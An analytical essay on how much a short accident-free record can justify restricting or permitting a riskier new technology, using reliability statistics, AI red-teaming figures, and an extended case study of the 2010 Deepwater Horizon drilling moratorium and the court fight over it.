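# Whether a short safety record can justify restricting a new technology with greater potential risks

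## What a record without accidents can show

A safety record, or track record, consists of the accidents and failures observed over a known amount of use, called exposure. Airlines measure exposure in flights, oil companies in wells, nuclear operators in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and AI developers in queries. A new technology has little exposure. When operators move an old technology to a setting where an accident could do more harm, it also has little exposure in the new setting, because most of its record comes from elsewhere.

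Officials deciding whether to restrict a new technology with greater potential risks usually hear two arguments: that its record is good, so no restriction is necessary, and that its record is too short to show anything, so caution is due. People have made both arguments about deepwater drilling, nuclear power, genetic engineering, twin-engine flights across oceans and driverless cars. They now make them about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

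Both arguments lack a premise. The first needs the claim that the exposure was large enough, and close enough to the planned use, to rule out the failures people fear. The second needs a claim about what to do when evidence is missing. That could be a burden of proof (a rule about which side loses if the evidence is insufficient) or an estimate that a restriction would prevent or uncover more harm than it causes. A short record is weak evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger, and how weak it is can be calculated.

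### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a technology fails with the same probability p, and that the outcome of one use has no influence on the next. The chance that n uses all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long clean run surprising. To find the highest p that remains plausible, set the chance of the clean run at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were 3/n or more, n trials would pass without a failure at most one time in twenty.

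*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Drug regulators reason the same way. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline on drugs for long-term use, accepts data on 100 patients treated for a year as part of the safety file. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the agency takes the true one-year rate to be no more than 3%.

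A hypothetical product with 1,000 uses and no failures could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses, so at 0.3% it would be 3,000 over a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models answering queries in bulk. The product's record is compatible with 3,000 failures and with none, but it does not make 3,000 likely. The makers would need three million uses without a failure to lower the limit to one failure per million.

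All this assumes independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption and lets each outcome depend on the one before. At the extreme, every outcome repeats the previous one. A run of successes of any length then has probability 1 − p, the same as one success, so 1,000 successes are no more evidence of safety than one. Few real systems behave that way, but in many the outcomes are partly dependent. Units of one design share its flaws, and a common-cause failure (one flaw that makes many units, or several safeguards, fail together) may occur only under a condition that none of them has yet met. For example, a thousand units running through the same mild winter provide much less evidence about cold weather than a thousand independent trials would.

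### What the observer believed beforehand

The rule of three calculates a limit from the record alone, while Bayesian statistics can also include what people already know about the technology. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of p, and updates it with the record to get a posterior. With a uniform prior, which treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, n uses without failure give a posterior mean of 1/(n + 2). For the invented product, that is about 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 expected failures in a million uses, a third of the rule of three's limit.

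A uniform prior is a strange assumption for most machines, since it puts the average failure rate at one in two before the first use. An engineer might instead expect about one failure in 1,000 uses, and hold that view as firmly as if 1,000 earlier uses had produced one failure. The two priors give the following estimates after a clean record.

| Uses without failure | Estimate from uniform prior | Estimate from engineer's prior |
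|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.099% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.0010% | 0.00099% |

After ten uses without an accident, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 80, and the engineer's estimate has hardly changed. The number of uses affects the estimates more than the initial assumptions do only at the bottom of the table.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare an established X-ray contrast agent, which causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, with a new agent that has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known rate of the old one. An analyst who expected the two agents to be similar, and who was 95% sure beforehand that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%, would get an upper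 limit of 0.11% from the same patients. Choosing a prior that expresses ignorance doesn't stop the result from depending on the prior, because several such priors are in common use and here they give limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

So people who disagree about what a short record shows often disagree about their priors. They would do better to argue openly about what they know of the design and of similar designs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can introduce assumptions that nobody has defended. They favour conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor can justify.

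Pessimistic assumptions can overstate a risk or understate it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when an analyst combines several such limits. But a pessimistic false-positive rate for a medical test can make a disorder look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, and at 5.3% with the posterior mean.

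### Frequency and severity

A safety record can contain a lot of information about how often a technology fails (the failure rate) but almost none about how much harm a failure does (the severity).

Suppose that the invented product had suffered 20 minor accidents in its 1,000 uses, each causing a loss of 1. The rate of minor accidents is then about 2%, and the average loss from them is 0.02 per use. Suppose also that a major accident, with a loss of a million, is possible but has never occurred. By the rule of three, its rate could be as high as 0.3%, which means an expected loss of up to 3,000 per use. The minor accidents are valuable warnings if major accidents grow out of the same causes, but no number of them would narrow that estimate if major accidents have a separate cause.

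In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) mention the American Bell system's telephone switches. Across very many installations, the switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

More recent work on testing AI systems has the same gap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for stopping tests once the probability of meeting a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen threshold. The method limits the probability of such a failure but not its severity, which could be trivial or ruinous. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on AI agents that carry out long tasks, makes explicit that a clean record bounds risk only when combined with a model of how much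 harm failures cause.

A short record without accidents can still be good evidence about common harms, even if it is useless for rare ones. Kaur (2026) illustrates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* with red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur takes a test of 520 prompts that produces no harm and calculates how far the result should shift the odds from a given harm rate towards half that rate. For a rate of 1%, the odds shift by a factor of about 14, and for 0.1%, by a factor of 1.3. For a rate of one in 100,000, the result barely changes the odds.

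The European Medicines Agency approves drugs even though it does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. Its reasons for asking for a larger or longer record include a warning from animal studies, a known harm from a related drug, and a benefit too small to justify much risk, but not the shortness of the record alone.

### Carrying a record into a new setting

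Transfer means using a record earned by one system or setting as evidence about another. Nearly every short record comes with a longer one that somebody proposes to transfer. The standard engineering definition, which Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, quote, makes reliability the ability to perform a function "under stated conditions for a stated period of time". They treat it as the joint product of design, manufacture, use, maintenance and later modifications. A change in any of these can break the link between the old record and the new case. For a record to carry over in full, four things have to match:

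- the mechanism, so that accidents would come about in the same way in both settings;
- the conditions of use, including the loads, the surroundings and the people in charge;
- the safeguards, which must be as able to stop a failure from turning into an accident as they were before;
- the worst case, so that an accident which gets past the safeguards does no more harm than it would have done in the old setting.

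The new technology may match the old one only in part. If only the worst case has changed, the old record is still good evidence of how often accidents will happen, but the analyst has to estimate their severity some other way. A change in the safeguards makes the old record less useful, because it includes the accidents that the old safeguards failed to stop but omits those they prevented. Drilling for oil in deep water involves such a change, since divers cannot reach a failed wellhead on the deep seabed as they can in shallow water.

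Conditions of use often change when a technology is released. The US drug regulator's *Guidance for Industry* notes that soon after approval, a medicine may reach far more patients than it did in the trials, and in different settings. For AI, Kaur adds a requirement with no close parallel in engineering: passing a test must reflect a general property of the model, not just a learned ability to pass such tests.

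Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of whether two software projects are similar enough for one's record to count as evidence about the other. They ask whether building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands, and leave the question open. Even perfect similarity gives less assurance than people expect. If a development method has produced n good systems out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next system is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good systems out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next is bad.

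### Failure rates too low for testing

Some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible test could confirm they meet the requirement. Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, one critical system used across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts out ignorant of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a run without failures gives even odds that the program will last as long again. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion hours without failure, which would take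 about 114,000 years on one machine.

A strong prior can make up for a short record, but the conclusion then rests on the prior rather than the record. In the paper's example, the goal is to show that a program has even odds of running for a million hours without failing, based on a 1,000-hour test. One prior that gives this result already assigned the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began.

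Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion that year using classical statistics, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 tested at once, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

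Repairing faults as they appear does not make the method work. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total running time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve reliability less.

The limit depends on how fast exposure can accumulate. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which handles one input a month, and which testers can run at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be sped up this way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical ceiling from their earlier article. They wrote that cheap computing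 had since made very long simulated tests possible, and that the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

A system's failure rate may be low even if nobody can demonstrate it, and regulators have acted on that possibility. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner dependent on flight-critical computers, although the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the software. In such a case, according to Littlewood and Strigini, society can deploy the system with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or set a less demanding requirement for its first years and openly defend that as a political judgment about acceptable risk.

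### What can stand in for exposure

When engineers cannot test a whole system for long enough, they test its parts and calculate the system's reliability from the results. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes how makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then bearings and other components, and finally the complete engine. This lets them find most flaws while they are cheap to fix. NASA instead designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once, so when cracks appeared in the turbine blades, the cause was hard to isolate.

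The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose either of two safeguards can prevent an accident, and each has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three limits the failure rate of each to 0.3%. If they fail independently, the analyst may multiply the two limits, which gives a limit of about one in 110,000 for both failing together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reports a 2020 result that, without independence, gives a limit of about three divided by the total number of tests, here 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The second safeguard then halves the limit instead of cutting it by a factor of more than 300.

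Testing can seldom settle which estimate of joint failure is right. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that did find joint failures, because its programs were less reliable. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and across a million inputs the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

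Near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not, are more common than accidents, so even a short record may include some. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before *Challenger*'s last launch. NASA's managers put the chance of a loss at one in 100,000 per flight, and its working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the lack of accidents could hardly show which estimate was better. But on some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman argued that there was no safety factor, because the rings were not designed to erode at all, and the fact that they did meant that nobody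 understood the joint.

His reading is sounder. A near miss justifies confidence only when investigators know what prevented the accident and can expect it to prevent the next one. Kaur's figures suggest that a single bad event deserves a lot of attention when the harm is rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, one harmful output among 520 trials provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

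The records of similar systems can help estimate the risk of a new one that has seen little use. The range safety officer at the Shuttle's launch site had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about one in 25. Feynman lowered this to about one in 50 for mature designs, since makers find and correct many errors in the first few flights, and he thought special care might bring it below one in 100. NASA replied that those rockets carried no crew, but gave no reason why a crew would make a booster less likely to fail. The Shuttle programme ended with two vehicles lost in 135 flights.

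### When waiting is worth its cost

Whether to restrict a technology while its record is short also depends on what people would lose under the restriction and what they would learn in the meantime. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker waits for a finding that could change it.

A technology yields benefits of 2 a year for ten years. There is a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cost 1,000. Deploying now brings 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 10, so it is worth 10. The alternative is a moratorium, a temporary halt that a government orders or the developers agree on. It lasts one year, which leaves 18 in benefits, and during that year researchers carry out a study. If the flaw exists, the study finds it with probability d, and the technology stays on the shelf. Otherwise deployment goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

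18(1 − 0.01d) − 10(1 − d) = 8 + 9.82d

The first term is the benefit, which society forgoes in the rare case where the study finds a flaw. The second is the expected loss from a flaw that the study misses. Waiting beats deploying now if 8 + 9.82d exceeds 10, which requires a d above about 0.20. A perfect study would raise the value of waiting to almost 18. A moratorium during which nobody learns anything has a d of zero and is worth 8, less than the 10 from deploying now. So a severe worst case does not justify a pause unless somebody can also name the study and give reasons to think that it would find the flaw.

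The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of a flaw. If the chance were 0.2% or less, even a perfect study would not justify the year's delay. Above 2%, deploying now does more harm than good on average, so waiting must be compared with giving up the technology. At 5%, for example, waiting is the better of those two only if the study would catch the flaw at least about two times in three. A short record seldom establishes the chance of a flaw this precisely. An analyst who started from a uniform prior and used only the record of similar technologies would need about 490 predecessors, all without such a flaw, to reach an estimate of 0.2%.

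The example also treats deployment as a single step in which any flaw does its full damage. Staged deployment, where each step is taken only after the previous one has gone well, can do better than either option if small-scale use would expose the flaw with only a small part of that damage. It does not protect against a flaw that appears only at full scale.

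## Deepwater oil drilling and the 2010 moratorium

By early 2010, oil companies had drilled thousands of wells in the deep waters of the Gulf of Mexico without a large spill. On 20 April, an explosion and fire destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig that was finishing BP's exploratory Macondo well in 4,992 feet of water. Eleven workers died. Oil flowed from the well for almost three months, and the US government suspended most other deepwater drilling while it reviewed its safety rules.

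In the dispute over the suspension, a federal judge faulted the government for disregarding the safety records of the other rigs in the Gulf. The Secretary of the Interior answered that deepwater drilling was too new for its record to carry much weight.

### The record before Macondo

The Department of the Interior's *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) summarized the safety record of offshore drilling five weeks after the explosion. Companies had drilled more than 50,000 wells in the federal part of the Gulf since 1947. Nearly 4,000 of these were in more than 1,000 feet of water, and about 700 were in 5,000 feet or more. Over the previous 30 years, spills of 50 barrels or more from rigs and platforms in federal waters had totaled about 27,000 barrels of oil. The rate of blowouts (uncontrolled flows of oil or gas from a well) had not risen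 as companies moved into deeper water.

The rule of three works only for an event that has not happened in the trials counted. It cannot be used for blowouts in general, because 15 of them had killed at least one person since 1956. For the full set of wells, it also cannot be used for blowouts that spill more than 1,000 barrels, because the officials listed seven in federal waters between 1964 and 1970, including one off Santa Barbara, California, that spilled 80,000 barrels. They listed none from 1971 to 2009. No well in the federal Gulf had ever spilled a million barrels, so the rule can be used for blowouts of that size with all three counts.

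The table gives the highest plausible rate of such blowouts per well, at 95% confidence. The last column includes Macondo. One failure in n trials, rather than none, raises this upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

| Wells counted | Number | Limit before Macondo | Limit with Macondo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wells in the federal Gulf | 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Wells in more than 1,000 feet of water | 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 840 |
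| Wells in 5,000 feet or more | 700 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 230 |

The bottom row does not change because Macondo was eight feet too shallow to be included, though any engineer would still treat the accident as evidence about wells in 5,000 feet of water. The limits depend heavily on which wells the analyst counts. The choice between the first row and the second matters most, since counting every well in the Gulf gives a limit less than a tenth of the one from counting only the deep wells.

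In *Options regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Bromwich (2010), the new head of the offshore regulator, cited an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that a six-month halt would affect 50 to 100 wells. That suggests 100 to 200 deepwater wells a year. At that pace, the limit of one blowout in 1,300 wells would mean a million-barrel blowout every 7 to 13 years. The record before Macondo was therefore compatible with anything from about one disaster a decade to none in a century.

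The safety record was still useful evidence. Suppose the true rate of large blowouts is either one in 1,000 wells or one in 10,000. A record of 4,000 wells without a large blowout is about 37 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Even with one large blowout, the record is nearly four times as likely under the lower rate, so Macondo did not prove that large deepwater blowouts are common.

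These calculations assume that the wells were independent and alike, and both assumptions make the industry's record look like stronger evidence of safety than it was. Deepwater wells shared contractors and types of equipment, and companies were moving towards deeper water and more difficult reservoirs, so a well from 1996 is weaker evidence about one from 2010 than the calculations assume. The spill figures had also stopped improving. In the 1990s, companies produced about 1.6 million barrels of oil for every barrel they spilled from rigs and platforms, but in the following decade they produced only 296,000. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita wrecked many platforms in that decade, so the change may have had little to do with depth.

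### How large a spill could be

Macondo released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil, about 180 times what all the rigs and platforms in federal waters had spilled in the previous 30 years. From 1964 to 2009, offshore operations in federal waters, including pipelines, spilled about 30 barrels for each million produced. Adding Macondo's oil to the spill total raises that average to about 310.

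Regulators had planned for a much smaller spill. The environmental review covering Macondo had considered no spill above 4,600 barrels, according to *Regulatory Blowout*, a paper by Flournoy, Andreen and colleagues for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Regulators had expected all drilling in the region to spill a total of 11,000 to 31,000 barrels over 40 years. Those figures were close to past experience, which was a poor guide because past spills had come mostly from shallow wells or from minor failures.

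The spill response plans that oil companies had already filed with regulators were a better guide than the spill record to how bad a deepwater blowout could be. Bromwich lists the worst cases from five companies' plans. For an exploratory well, BP gave 250,000 barrels a day, and the other four gave between 40,000 and 236,780. Companies can estimate such figures from the reservoir and the design of the well without waiting for an accident.

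Data from foreign wells would also have helped. In June 1979, the Ixtoc I exploratory well blew out in Mexican waters, about 50 miles off the Yucatán Peninsula. It released more than three million barrels before crews controlled it in March 1980. In 2009, the Montara well blew out in the Timor Sea off Australia and flowed for more than ten weeks. Both wells were in less than 300 feet of water, so neither counts as a deepwater failure, but they show that offshore drilling as a whole did not have a clean record. The two wells add one failure to that record if a failure means a spill of at least a million barrels, and two if it means a blowout lasting at least ten weeks.

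An analyst who includes foreign accidents must also include the foreign wells that had none. If Ixtoc is the only failure counted, the limit for all offshore wells stays at or below one in 16,700 as long as the worldwide total is at least 79,000 wells. Counting both accidents raises the required total to about 105,000. Including foreign wells might therefore not have made large blowouts look more frequent. The foreign accidents mainly showed how severe a large blowout could be and how long it could last, and Ixtoc had shown this in the southern part of the same Gulf.

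### What changed in deep water

The main safeguard against a blowout is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and hydraulic rams on top of the well. Some rams close around the drill pipe, and others, called shear rams, cut through the pipe and seal the well.

In up to about 500 feet of water, companies can use a jack-up rig, which stands on the seabed and keeps the blowout preventer above the surface, where the crew can reach it and often repair it in place. In deeper water the rig floats, and the preventer usually sits on the seabed. Its controls are more complex, and crews can work on it only with remotely operated vehicles. If the crew doesn't notice gas entering the well in time, the gas can pass the preventer and expand rapidly as it moves up the riser, the pipe that connects the well to the rig. The crew can then only try to divert it.

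Some floating platforms keep the preventer on deck, where it is easier to repair. But the riser below must then hold the full pressure of the well while currents shake it, and if it breaks, oil escapes beneath the preventer. Bromwich's staff ranked seabed preventers as the riskiest, preventers on floating platforms as the next riskiest, and those on jack-up rigs as much safer.

A deepwater blowout is also likely to do more harm than one in shallow water. Deepwater reservoirs can flow 5 to 10 times faster than shallow ones, and crews need longer to bring equipment to the well. At Macondo, crews first tried to close the blowout preventer with remotely operated vehicles. They then lowered a dome over the leak, but gas and cold water formed icy crystals called hydrates, which made the dome float. Forcing heavy drilling mud into the well also failed. BP and its contractors had to design and build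 much of the equipment while the oil was flowing.

The safety record from shallow water only partly applies to deep water, where safeguards are harder to maintain and the worst case is larger. The record is still some evidence of how often crews lose control of wells, because they do so in similar ways at any depth, for example when cement fails or when they miss an inflow of gas, and the rate of blowouts per well had stayed level as drilling moved deeper. It is much weaker evidence of what happens after a crew loses control. Government lawyers went too far when they argued in a court exhibit, the Department of the Interior's *Key Assertions from the Secretary's Decision Memorandum of July 12, 2010* (2010), that the shallow-water record could not support any conclusions about safety in deep water.

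*The impact of water depth on safety and environmental performance* (Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden, 2013) later analysed incidents that companies had reported from production platforms in the Gulf between 1996 and 2010, including blowouts, injuries and oil spills. After adjusting for each platform's age, output and number of producing wells, it found that an extra 100 feet of water was associated with an 8.5% higher probability of an incident. If that increase compounds, 1,000 feet of extra depth would more than double the probability.

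The study covers platforms that produce oil from finished wells, but the Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig. The study's data include many minor incidents, and companies may differ in how fully they report them. A correlation also does not show that depth itself causes accidents. The economists acknowledge this and call for more research on causes. They recommend closer monitoring of deepwater platforms, a much milder measure than a halt.

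### The suspension of May 2010

On 30 April, President Obama gave Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. The report of 27 May proposed stricter rules for blowout preventers, cementing and well control. Its summary also recommended a six-month moratorium on new wells drilled from floating rigs, and a halt to drilling on 33 wells that already had permits. Salazar ordered the suspension the next day in a one-page memorandum. A notice to the companies then defined deep water as water deeper than 500 feet.

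According to the summary, seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the recommendations. The experts had reviewed the safety measures, but officials added the blanket moratorium after that review was finished. The draft the experts reviewed had proposed a narrower halt, limited to exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. Five of the seven, together with three other experts, publicly disagreed with the blanket moratorium. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, appeals judge Southwick (2013) mentions an inspector general's finding that White House officials had inappropriately modified the report after the review.

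Hornbeck Offshore, which runs supply ships for deepwater rigs, sued along with about 40 other companies, arguing that the suspension was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which American courts can set aside an agency's decision. Judges applying this test ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and rationally connected the facts to its choice. They may not replace the agency's policy with one they prefer. An agency fails the test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had not considered an obvious alternative.

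On 22 June 2010, Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the suspension in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. He found that Salazar's report dealt only with BP and the Deepwater Horizon, and did not analyze any danger from the 33 permitted wells. The department had not considered the safety records of the other rigs, most of which had passed inspections since the explosion. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The report discussed the difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the suspension began at 500 feet. Salazar also had not considered narrower options, such as suspending each rig until it met the new rules.

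The ruling was a preliminary injunction, so the companies had to show, among other things, that they were likely to win. It did not find that deepwater drilling was safe, and Feldman accepted that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh the harm to the companies. Most of his criticism of the government's reasoning is sound. The department had an argument for setting the boundary at 500 feet, since floating rigs take over at about that depth, but it did not make that argument in its report.

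Feldman's argument about the safety record itself was weaker. He wrote that only about three blowouts had occurred since 1969, all of them outside the Gulf. The Department of the Interior's May report lists two in federal waters in 1970 alone, which together spilled 83,000 barrels, and Ixtoc was in the Gulf, though on the Mexican side. He also saw a conflict between the report's finding that the blowout rate had not risen and its warning about deep water. But the warning was about the difficulty of containing a blowout once it had begun, and blowouts can become more severe without becoming more frequent.

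Tests of shear rams provided evidence independent of the accident record. In one study, three of six rigs' rams failed to cut their pipe samples at a set pressure. A 2004 study tested various rams on 214 pipe samples and recorded 16 failures, all with one combination of ram and pipe. Feldman could not see how this supported halting drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. His objection was reasonable, because rams that fail in a laboratory are a concern at any depth. The results better supported checking that every rig's rams could cut its pipe, which the regulator already nominally required.

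### The second suspension

Salazar appealed, but on 12 July he withdrew the first suspension and ordered another, to last until 30 November. The new suspension covered practically the same drilling, but he now defined it by equipment, applying it to wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed or on a floating facility. He also gave a much longer explanation, in the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*.

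Salazar offered three grounds for the moratorium and considered each sufficient by itself. The first was drilling safety. The Macondo well's blowout preventer was still on the seabed, nobody knew why it had failed, and the department needed time to learn more and write new rules. The second was containment. BP had failed to stop the flow in more than 80 days, and executives had told Congress that the industry was not ready to stop a deepwater blowout.

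The third ground was the shortage of clean-up equipment. Nearly 39,000 people and about 6,500 vessels were already working on the spill. In March 2010, BP had reported that it could skim and remove 491,721 barrels a day, but by early July its skimmers had averaged fewer than 900. The head of ExxonMobil testified that the oil companies' response plans looked alike because they relied on the same ships and equipment. One large spill could use up these shared resources, so other companies could not offer much help with a second.

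Salazar acknowledged that deepwater drilling had a good safety record, but called it "of limited relevance" because the industry had begun in earnest only in the late 1990s and a devastating accident had now happened. This was reasonable as a judgment about the severity of accidents, on which the earlier deepwater wells had provided almost no information, but less so as a judgment about their frequency. The number of wells drilled matters more than the industry's age in years, and nearly 4,000 wells were enough to cast doubt on a rate as high as one such accident per 1,000 wells, even with Macondo included.

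Inspectors had found no infractions on 27 of the 29 deepwater rigs they visited after the accident. He replied that the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its most recent inspections, so the inspections could do little to distinguish dangerous rigs from safe ones.

The best evidence that other rigs might share the danger came from the two relief wells that BP was drilling to stop the flow. Stricter new tests found performance problems in the blowout preventers on both wells. One had significant faults in its deadman system, which should close the well automatically if the rig loses both hydraulic pressure and its control signals. Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey, noted in a memorandum quoted by the Department of the Interior that nobody had tested this system at sea before, because the test involves cutting all power to the rig.

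Two preventers are a very small sample, but finding faults in both is informative. If fewer than 22% of all preventers had such faults, the chance of finding them in both would be below 5%. This calculation assumes a random sample, but both preventers served BP's wells. It also treats all performance problems as equal, though some were surely less serious. Still, only a few companies made preventers, and they used many standard components, so a common-cause failure was a realistic fear.

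The same finding weakened the case for a blanket halt. Technicians corrected the faults, and both preventers then passed their tests. If testing and repair could remove the problem, the government could have let each rig resume once its preventer passed, which is close to Feldman's suggestion of suspending rigs individually. Salazar would reply that testing preventers did not address the other two grounds for the halt, the lack of containment equipment and the shortage of ships.

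### The wells that industry wanted to drill

Industry representatives did not all oppose a pause. Consultants who met Salazar on 21 June told him that a moratorium was necessary, but that it should apply only to risky wells. By these they meant exploration in rock that nobody had drilled before, the deepening of old wells into such rock, and wells with very high pressure and temperature. Bromwich gives their list of less risky work, starting with what they considered the safest:

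- wells that stop before they reach oil or gas;
- wells for disposing of water in rock that does not produce oil;
- work that re-enters an existing well or branches off from it;
- wells that inject water or gas into a producing reservoir;
- development wells, which tap a reservoir that the company already knows;
- workovers, which restore the output of an existing well;
- the upper part of deep exploration wells, down to the base of the salt layer;
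- wells that map the edges of a discovery without producing from it.

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, made a similar proposal four days later. The regulator's engineers agreed with much of it. They considered development wells less risky than exploration wells, such as Macondo, because operators already know the pressures and rock strength, and they described injection wells as routine. They also noted that a leak from a gas reservoir does much less environmental damage than an oil leak.

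Salazar accepted part of the list, and his July order exempted workovers, completions, and wells for injection and disposal. He refused to exempt development wells and most of the rest, saying that they still posed too much risk and that he needed more information. Bromwich had pointed out that the proposals dealt only with the chance of a blowout and not with containment or clean-up. But making a blowout much less likely reduces the expected harm from a well even when nobody is ready to respond. Salazar did not estimate how much risk the lower-risk wells would add, so he could not show that stopping them was worth the cost.

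Salazar also rejected an option in Bromwich's memorandum that would have set criteria for resuming certain kinds of drilling early. Companies would have had to comply with new safety rules, submit containment plans and update their spill response plans, and the flow from Macondo would have had to stop. Salazar thought too many questions remained unanswered to write the criteria in July. His objection was somewhat reasonable, since the department was still collecting evidence, but his decision left companies with no way to qualify for an earlier return to drilling.

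### What the pause could prevent

The regulator estimated that the original six-month suspension would affect about 9,450 jobs directly and 13,800 indirectly, and would reduce the Gulf's oil and gas output in the following financial year by 4.4%, or $2.6 billion in gross value. Much of that output would be delayed rather than lost, and more than 85% of workers on offshore rigs and platforms had jobs that the suspension did not affect. The consultants warned that the suspension could increase risk, because the best rigs and most experienced crews would leave the Gulf and more tankers would have to bring in oil. Bromwich replied that no data supported the fears about crews and tankers, though he expected some rigs to leave.

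Salazar compared this with the damage from another Macondo and concluded that such a disaster would cost more than the suspension "if one were to occur". His comparison leaves out the probability of one. One large blowout in 4,000 wells suggests a 1.3% to 2.5% chance of another among the 50 to 100 wells that the pause would delay. By July, BP had spent about $3 billion on the response and set aside $20 billion for claims. On those figures, the expected damage from drilling the wells without a pause was about $300 million to $600 million. With BP's eventual costs of more than $60 billion, it would have been at least $800 million to $1.5 billion, not counting deaths or damage that nobody paid for.

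Even this assumes that the pause would remove all the risk from those wells. A pause postpones drilling, so it prevents harm only if something changes before drilling resumes. New rules could make later wells safer for decades, but the department could have written the same rules while drilling continued. The pause itself could reduce risk only at the wells that companies would have drilled before the rules and equipment were ready.

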